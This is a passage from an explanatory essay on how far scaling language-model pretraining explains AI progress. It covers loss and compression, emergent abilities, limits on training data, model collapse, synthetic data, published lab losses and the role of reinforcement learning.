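Much of the remaining loss is noise. No amount of training will let a model predict the digits of a stranger's phone number, for example. E is supposed to measure this unpredictability, but it is extrapolated, and other methods give different estimates. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, converts Hoffmann's value to 0.54 bits per character and finds that most other estimates for English are nearer 0.8. If most of a model's loss is noise, the small part that can still fall may include nearly everything worth learning.

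Loss is also an average over tokens, so it can barely change when a model improves greatly on rare but important ones. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and a better model raises the probability of the right result from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss at that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average over all thousand tokens falls by only 0.002. Slightly better prediction of copyright notices could lower the average by the same amount.

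Small improvements per token also add up. Moving from Chinchilla to the model ten times larger lowers the loss by 0.123 before rounding, which typically makes the real text of a 100-token passage e^12.3, or more than 200,000, times as probable. The larger model would also compress a million tokens to about 327 kilobytes, down from 349. It does this by using regularities in the text that the smaller model missed, but the file size doesn't show whether those regularities are about spelling or physics.

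### Compression and test scores

The idea that better compression amounts to greater intelligence is decades old, but there was little evidence about it for language models until Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, mostly too new to have been in its training data. Benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.95, even though the models came from different organisations and used different tokens.

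This result was striking at the time, but the test favored the hypothesis. It covered only base models with up to 72 billion parameters, on tasks that fit into about 2,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues also left out poorly trained models because their scores were too noisy, and those models are the most likely to depart from a straight line.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. On all 12 datasets, models with the same loss had about the same score whatever their size, so a small model with more training could match a large model with less.

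Later work found the same pattern across different architectures and even different tokenisers, but only when the training text was the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on this version of the rule. The restriction is serious because developers change their training text all the time. Two models can predict web pages equally well overall even though one was trained on far more mathematics. The restriction also complicates Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity as a common measure for AI developers, who train on different text.

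### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit sums right, but performance jumped at that size. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

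The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the next-token objective was to blame. Chinchilla failed too. Google then scaled PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, keeping the same basic design, and the larger version did better than chance. This is good evidence that scale alone can fix a failure that seems to call for a new idea, at least in this case.

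Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores make smooth progress look sudden. For example, if a model must get ten steps right to solve a problem, and its chance of getting each step right is p, its chance of solving the problem is p^10.

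| Each step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A researcher who scored only whole answers would see almost no improvement as the model's accuracy per step rose from 50% to 70%, and then a sudden jump. Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models that still scored near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long string of correct steps.

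Du and colleagues found that models' scores on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K stayed at chance level until the models' loss on their training text fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For MMLU, they replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can change smoothly, but the threshold remained. The multiple-choice format can't explain it either, since scores on a reading test with the same format rose from the start. Once the loss was below 2.2, the scores climbed gradually rather than jumping.

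Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training the same small models many times from different random starting points. Some runs acquired an ability and others did not, and the results formed separate clusters even on a continuous measure. A graph with one run at each size could therefore show a jump when only the probability of acquiring the ability had changed.

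The scoring argument explains many of the jumps but not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic on which even partial-credit scores rise sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. Whether a jump is real or a product of the scoring, a score stuck near zero is weak evidence that scaling has stopped working, because the model may be improving in ways the score conceals or may not yet have reached the threshold.

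### Forecasting ability from small runs

Developers would like to use a few cheap models to predict how an expensive one will perform. This often works for loss but usually not for abilities. Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks improve steadily, others level off and some get worse as models grow. Instead of using a formula, it trains a neural network on the records of earlier models. On 66 tasks, this network's forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

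Even forecasts of loss need more work than most researchers put in. Lourie and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, using many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are sensitive to their settings, and a badly tuned one makes the whole trend look wrong.

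Small models often score zero on difficult tests, which leaves no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving the models help. One method puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt, another shows the whole solution with some words hidden, and a third lets a stronger model influence each token. More help raises the score smoothly, much as a larger model does. The researchers could therefore use small models with hints to fit one S-shaped curve to both model size and amount of help, then use it to predict how a large model would score without hints.

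They tried this on GSM8K with the Delphi series of models. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, including the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

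This weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle. But the hints must come from either correct solutions or a stronger model. Both are easy to find for school mathematics, but neither exists for a problem that no person or machine has solved, so we can't yet use hints to predict when a larger model would start solving such problems.

### From loss to human level

A few researchers have tried to calculate how much scaling it would take to match people. The most careful attempt is the "Direct Approach" of Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge still can't tell after a text as long as a scientific paper, they argue, the model must be about as competent as the scientists it imitates.

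The connection to loss is neat. Suppose that the judge knows exactly how probable each token is for a human and for the model, and stops when the odds reach 10 to 1. On average, each token adds L − E to the logarithm of the odds. Real judges are slower by some factor s, so the number of tokens they need is about

T = s × ln(10) / (L − E)

With Hoffmann's constants and s = 10, the formula implies that Chinchilla would produce about 93 tokens before the judge detects it. The model ten times larger, which takes a hundred times the computation, would produce about 186, twice as many.

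Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines this with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. Its median date for AI that transforms the economy as much as the industrial revolution did is 2029, and its 90th percentile is 2084. Liu used the same method but considered it "virtually certain" that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT. Liu estimated that GPT-4 would last about 150 words, and that a model able to last for a 4,000-word paper would need two billion times GPT-4's computation. At GPT-4's prices, that would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

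Part of the difference is that Epoch AI expects computation to become cheaper and algorithms to improve, while Liu holds both fixed. But most of Liu's result depends on s, the slowness of human judges, which nobody has properly measured. Because length grows so slowly with computation, the cost depends on s raised to a power of about −6.5. Keeping Liu's other assumptions and changing only s gives these results:

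| Slowness of the judge (s) | Origin of the value | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low end of Liu's estimate | 18,000 years of world output |
| 10 | Liu's choice | 200 years |
| 14 | High end of Liu's estimate | 20 years |
| 53 | Median guess in Epoch AI's internal poll | About $400 billion |

Liu based the range of 5 to 14 on an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether the other party was a bot. Epoch AI based its estimate on answers from its own staff. The projected cost shifts from thousands of years of world output to the budget of a few large companies depending on which estimate one uses, so it supports only a weak conclusion.

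The scaling law adds more uncertainty. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a year later, the same increase in length takes about 100 million times the computation, rather than two billion times. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an online discussion of the approach, also questions whether E is related to human level. E is the limit for one architecture on one collection of text, and another architecture might have a different limit.

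Liu's argument has another problem. Barnett and Besiroglu offer their figure as an upper bound, because a model can be very good at a task without doing it the way humans do. A Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose. An enormous upper bound therefore shows only that perfect imitation would take an enormous amount of compute, not that the task itself is enormously difficult.

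*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) treats a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as a stand-in for AGI. Shukla plots scores against training computation and finds that they flatten out near 95%, with each tenfold increase in computation eventually adding less than one percentage point. But the curve is a sigmoid, which always flattens, and Shukla anchored it to just two models. Scores on any test with a maximum of 100% have to level off, even if the models keep improving. The curve also reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ operations, which is the amount Shukla estimates Anthropic had already used for Claude 4.1. By this measure AGI had more or less arrived in 2025, which suggests that the test was too easy rather than that scaling had stopped working.

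## Is there enough text to keep scaling?

By the Chinchilla ratio, a hundred times as much computation calls for about ten times as much text, and the supply of text is growing too slowly to keep up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples each year.

### Counting the text

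The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which the researchers revised in 2024. They estimated that Google indexes about 250 billion web pages, that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three numbers are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. When Villalobos and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

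Much of this text is useless for training. The researchers concluded from experiments with filtered web text that developers can use between 10% and 40% of the stock, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens, without losing much performance. They then multiplied this amount by 3 to 5, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

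In 2024 the largest training sets had around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. If this growth continues, a single training run will use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. This will happen about a year earlier if developers use more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio.

The training sets that developers have disclosed since then are smaller than this trend predicts. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought the largest to nearly 60 trillion tokens in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for a leading Chinese open-weight model. That is between a sixth and two-thirds of the usable text, not counting repetition. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for another model, though other tokenisers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

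These figures don't show how close the strongest models are to the limit, because the companies that build them rarely publish the size of their training sets. Developers of open models usually publish the size, but little else about the data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open releases. They found that 37 adequately reported the amount of training data, but only three adequately reported its breakdown by subject, and only two its breakdown by language. Outsiders usually can't tell how many of the tokens were written by people, or how many the model trained on more than once.

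### Repeating it

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Each pass through the text is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, some for one epoch and some for hundreds. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

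They summarised the results in a formula. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of extra epochs, the training is worth about as much as a single epoch on

U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

fresh tokens. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original text and 16 epochs about 10.5 times. However often the developer repeats the text, it is never worth more than 16 times the original.

This is too optimistic, because a model that trains on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues found this in models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem, since a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

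Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect of repetition more closely. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs when there were up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when there were 300. With only 500 million different tokens, their fitted curves showed the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, using more computation made the model worse.

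Chai and Xiong kept the training method fixed, but Kim and colleagues showed that a better method changes the limit. They used 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training to discourage memorisation. Loss then kept falling as models grew, towards a projected limit of 3.43. Next they trained several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their predictions. Three of these models together reached a loss below 3.43, the limit projected for a single model of unlimited size.

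Their best combination matched what ordinary training would achieve with 5.17 times as much text. They also trained one small model to imitate eight, keeping 83% of the benefit of averaging. The experiments used about 165,000 times less text than DeepSeek-V4, so expecting the same gain in a leading model requires some trust in their extrapolations. Still, the results suggest that ordinary training leaves a lot in the text unlearned, and that adding parameters alone doesn't extract it.

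### Code, private messages and video

Computer code can supplement ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python could have the same effect as doubling the text, even on tests of ordinary language alone. Developers already train on code. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), it made up about 17% of the training data for Meta's Llama 3. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried relaxing the filters that remove poor or duplicate text. They found that filtering helps mainly when the collection is noisy, so relaxing the filters on a noisy collection is a poor way to get more data.

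Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens of private text. Using all of it would postpone the limit by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also violate the writers' privacy, and rival companies control different parts of the text. Paying people to write more would not work as a general solution. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

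The same researchers roughly estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its videos to about 1,350 trillion. Even if each of these tokens were as useful for training as a token of text, adding them all to the indexed web would only about quadruple the stock, which is less than two years' growth at the old rate. Scientific data such as genome sequences are far more abundant, but there is little evidence that training on them makes a model better at language.

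### Training on what models write

OpenAI's language models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Training on such text risks model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and the models' writing gradually becomes less like what people wrote.

When language models train on text written by earlier models, the rarest information is lost first. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain medieval guild, and a model writes a million documents for its successor to train on. Even if each of those documents has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of mentioning the guild, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. A successor trained only on those documents then can't learn about the guild. Real models also make errors, which later models learn as if they were true.

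Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small Meta model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They first trained the model further on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token passage of the articles, had it write the next 64 tokens, and used the output to train the next generation. After several rounds, perplexity on real Wikipedia text had risen from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

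That last result is important, because nobody deletes the old web when new text appears. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old text with adding to it. They trained small models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The loss rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones. When the stories accumulated, it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" text in this experiment came from a model.)

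A simple case shows why the difference is so large. When the models are straight-line fits to noisy data, replacing the data adds the same error every time, so after n generations the error is n times the original. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only half of the total in the second generation and a third in the third. Its effect on the squared error shrinks with the square of that share, and the total is

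original error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65 times the original error. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

This answers the prediction of inevitable collapse fairly well, at least for text. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models still got slowly worse as data accumulated. Avoiding collapse is also a low standard for developers who want better models. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can do worse than one trained on real data alone.

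### How much does synthetic text help?

Synthetic text is text that models write for training. In most recent work on it, a model rewrites human documents, for example by turning a messy web page into clear prose or into questions and answers. For the largest controlled study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no better than training only on web text, and training only on invented textbooks was clearly worse.

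Part of that gain probably comes from cleaning up the text, since the web text in the comparison was unfiltered. Larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well, which is a reason for caution about scale. The evidence on model collapse was mixed. Rewritten text caused no deterioration, but mixtures with invented textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts. The study covered only one generation of training, so it can't show what happens after several.

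Rewriting can also stretch a small amount of text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave models of up to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla ratio calls for. Another model rewrote this text. It was trained with reinforcement learning to stay faithful to the source and to produce passages that the model in training could still learn from. The rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as repeating the original was. Yu and Xiong conclude that human text is underused rather than exhausted.

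This is encouraging, but the rewriting model had learned from trillions of tokens. The faithfulness reward is meant to keep that outside knowledge out of the new text, though it is hard to be sure that none gets in. Other gains are smaller. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that, for a model with 300 million parameters, plain rephrasing was as useful as having 1.48 times as much original text. Adding generated reasoning that connects one part of a document to the next raised this to 1.80 times.

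### More text without more information

A count of tokens is a poor measure of how much a model can still learn. With either set of constants for the Chinchilla formula, going from 33 trillion to 400 trillion tokens of text lowers the predicted loss by only 0.01 to 0.03. These amounts of text are far outside the range where the formula was tested, and a small average improvement can include large gains on rare subjects. But most of the unused web probably repeats what models have already learned. Useful text is already scarce in some areas, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists mathematics, medicine, good code and languages other than English.

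Developers can also have plenty of text and still run out of useful training signal. A hundred paraphrases of an article about a chemical reaction may help a model learn what the article reports, but they can't show it what happens at a temperature nobody has tried. New information has to come from another source, such as an experiment or a program that checks a proof. This is why Villalobos and colleagues consider synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where checking an answer is relatively easy. They are less sure it will work for ordinary language.

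Genewein and colleagues think getting from AGI to superintelligence will probably require data that people did not write. One source they describe resembles the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. A model uses extra computation to search for a better answer than its usual one, then trains on that answer, and the improved model repeats the process from a better starting point. Simulations and agents that act in an environment can similarly supply more data. More computation produces more data from all of these sources, so Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of human text may slow progress without stopping it.

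Their argument is strongest where a simulator or a checker already exists. Nobody has one for a theory about the causes of a war, and a model that trained on its own unverified theories could become more confident without becoming more accurate. Anyone who claims that scale alone is enough also can't count on such search and feedback, and has to rely mainly on repeating and rewriting existing text. If training sets resumed growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, a technique that made every token five times as useful would delay the shortage by less than two years.

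## How much recent progress came from scaling text prediction?

Pretraining has not stalled, despite the limited supply of text. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own curve in December. Laboratories rarely publish such numbers for their best models. Combined with public test scores, the published losses allow a rough estimate of how much recent progress came from better text prediction and how much from later training.

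### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Pachocki, who published OpenAI's figures, argues that most advances in AI draw on the intelligence of an ever better text predictor. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14. The mathematical model's loss is only 0.15 per token lower than GPT-4's, but over 100 tokens it typically assigns the real text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

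OpenAI tests how well its models predict its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. Every model since GPT-3.5 has predicted the same text, so their losses are much easier to compare than losses from different laboratories, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement.

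The loss has fallen faster since February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

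Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Training for recent models focuses more on code, so their loss could fall faster on code than on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Open-weight models, which anyone can test, provide some evidence against Ord's explanation. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 of them on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that those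 that predicted one kind of text well also predicted the others well.

Mowshowitz also worries about tokenisers. The tokeniser that splits text for GPT-4o has about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary as GPT-4's. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, pretraining improved somewhat more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the figures suggest.

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation for the sudden fall in 2026. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then around March 2026 finished a model code-named Spud, which put two years of research into use at once, and that it also had spare computing power to scale up further. If so, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects OpenAI clearing a backlog and is a poor guide to future progress. Anthropic's loss fits this explanation reasonably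 well. It also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was smaller, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Pachocki is more optimistic, and thinks a similar run of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

### Same loss, different ability

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He was also the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. (The two were debating whether laboratories should use loss to set shared limits on AI development.)

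To show what loss leaves out, Kaplan compared it with a capability index. The best-known public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Indices of this kind assume that a model's expected score on a test is roughly

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the results together gives every model a θ, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

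Anthropic has an index of its own. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists its scores for four OpenAI models, which closely match those of Epoch AI:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, probably because OpenAI built both on the same base model. Yet o1 scores about 15 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, and o3, with almost the same loss, scores 22 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

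GPT-4.5 is the closest thing in the table to a test of scale alone, because it was larger than GPT-4o but lacked the reasoning training of o1 and o3. It beat GPT-4o by 7 to 10 points, so scaling did help. But o3 scored 10 to 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite being worse at predicting text. Size may not explain all of GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o either, since GPT-4.1, a cheaper model without reasoning training, also scored 137 on Epoch AI's index.

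The contrast is larger over a longer period. On Epoch AI's index, the score of OpenAI's best model rose 26 points, from 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 152 (GPT-5.2, December 2025), or about 9.5 points a year, while the loss barely changed. For comparison, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 20 points apart.

Loss can also make a capable model look weak. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. If the test text contains a single Z, the model's loss is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Real models aren't like that, but Kaplan warns that a developer can shift the loss by changing how it trains a model or formats the test.

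### Training by trial, and time to think

The main thing that separates o1 from GPT-4o is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

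advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. The method limits how much a single update can change the model and adds a penalty for moving far from the original model.

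If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Useful problems are therefore ones the model solves on some attempts but not others, and as it improves, it needs harder ones. Yang and colleagues describe systems in which one model sets problems for another and adjusts the difficulty. Scaling now includes writing good problems and checkers as well as collecting text.

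In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the clearest demonstration of what this training can do. The company trained its base model, V3, with reinforcement learning alone, and the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The improvement can't have come from better pretraining, because the base model was the same.

DeepSeek's researchers then had the model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7%. Generating many answers is a second way to use test-time compute, besides a longer chain of reasoning. A developer pays for pretraining once but pays for test-time compute every time the model answers a question.

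Results also improve as developers scale up reinforcement learning and test-time compute. OpenAI (2025) reported that large-scale reinforcement learning, like pretraining, gives better performance with more computation. For o3, it increased both the computation used for reinforcement learning and the time the model spends reasoning tenfold, and still saw clear gains from each.

This progress was rapid partly because reinforcement learning started from a small amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and that the reinforcement learning that turned it into the reasoning model R1 added about 0.6 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth as much. It estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much computation as pretraining for o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4. While reinforcement learning is a small part of the total,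 a developer can increase it tenfold without using much more computation overall. Once it uses as much computation as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total more than five times as large. The gains of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have required unusually little additional computation.

### New abilities or old ones?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining has already taught, Pachocki is right to emphasize the predictor, even though the gains don't appear in the prediction loss. If reinforcement learning also adds new abilities, improving the predictor is only part of what is needed.

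Yang Yue and colleagues argued for the first possibility in a 2025 paper, "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?". They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually solved more problems when both had dozens or hundreds.

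To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 3% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, the model solves seven of them 70% of the time and never solves the other three. The average score on a single attempt rises from 3% to 49%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model will still solve only seven.

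With enough attempts, a model could also guess the right number. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found sound solutions to most of the hard problems they examined. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

Researchers at Nvidia replied a month later in "ProRL", arguing that earlier experiments had trained models too briefly and on too narrow a range of problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some of the puzzles, the original model failed however many attempts it got, while the trained one solved nearly all of them. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, extra attempts helped it more than they helped the trained model, as Yue and colleagues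 had found.

Later work partly reconciles these results. In September 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to combine more than two, which it had never practised. In December, Charlie Zhang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve when given many attempts at each problem, but only on problems slightly beyond what they had already mastered. To carry a skill into a new setting, a model needed at least a little exposure to that setting in pretraining.

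This is roughly what we would expect from the formula for the advantage. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so training has to start with problems the pretrained model can sometimes solve. But each round of training can make slightly harder problems solvable, and after many rounds the model may solve problems it had almost no chance of solving at the start. Crediting a base model with an ability is also not very useful if it would need a billion attempts to show it. Both sides may be describing the same process, with Yue and colleagues looking at a shorter stretch of it than the Nvidia group.

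Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge. The puzzle results suggest that long reinforcement learning does more than provide access, but they don't make the knowledge less necessary.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's study, published on 30 November 2026, is the most direct attempt to separate the two sources of progress. It covers every open-weight reasoning model with an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. The 19 models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after the models' training data ended, corrected for differences in tokenisers,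 and fitted the formula

ECI = constant + b × loss + c × release date

Here c is how much the score rises each year among models with the same loss. The fit accounted for 90% of the variation in scores and gave c = 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. So about half of the progress would have happened even if base models had stopped getting better at predicting text.

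The result barely changed with the kind of text used to measure loss. It changed more when Ivanov looked at models from a single laboratory, but stayed within the margin of error.

Besides reinforcement learning, the 52% includes any improvement that raises test scores without lowering the loss, such as better example answers or training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. The two contributions may also be harder to separate than the formula suggests. If reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model, part of each gain depends on both and can't be credited to either alone.

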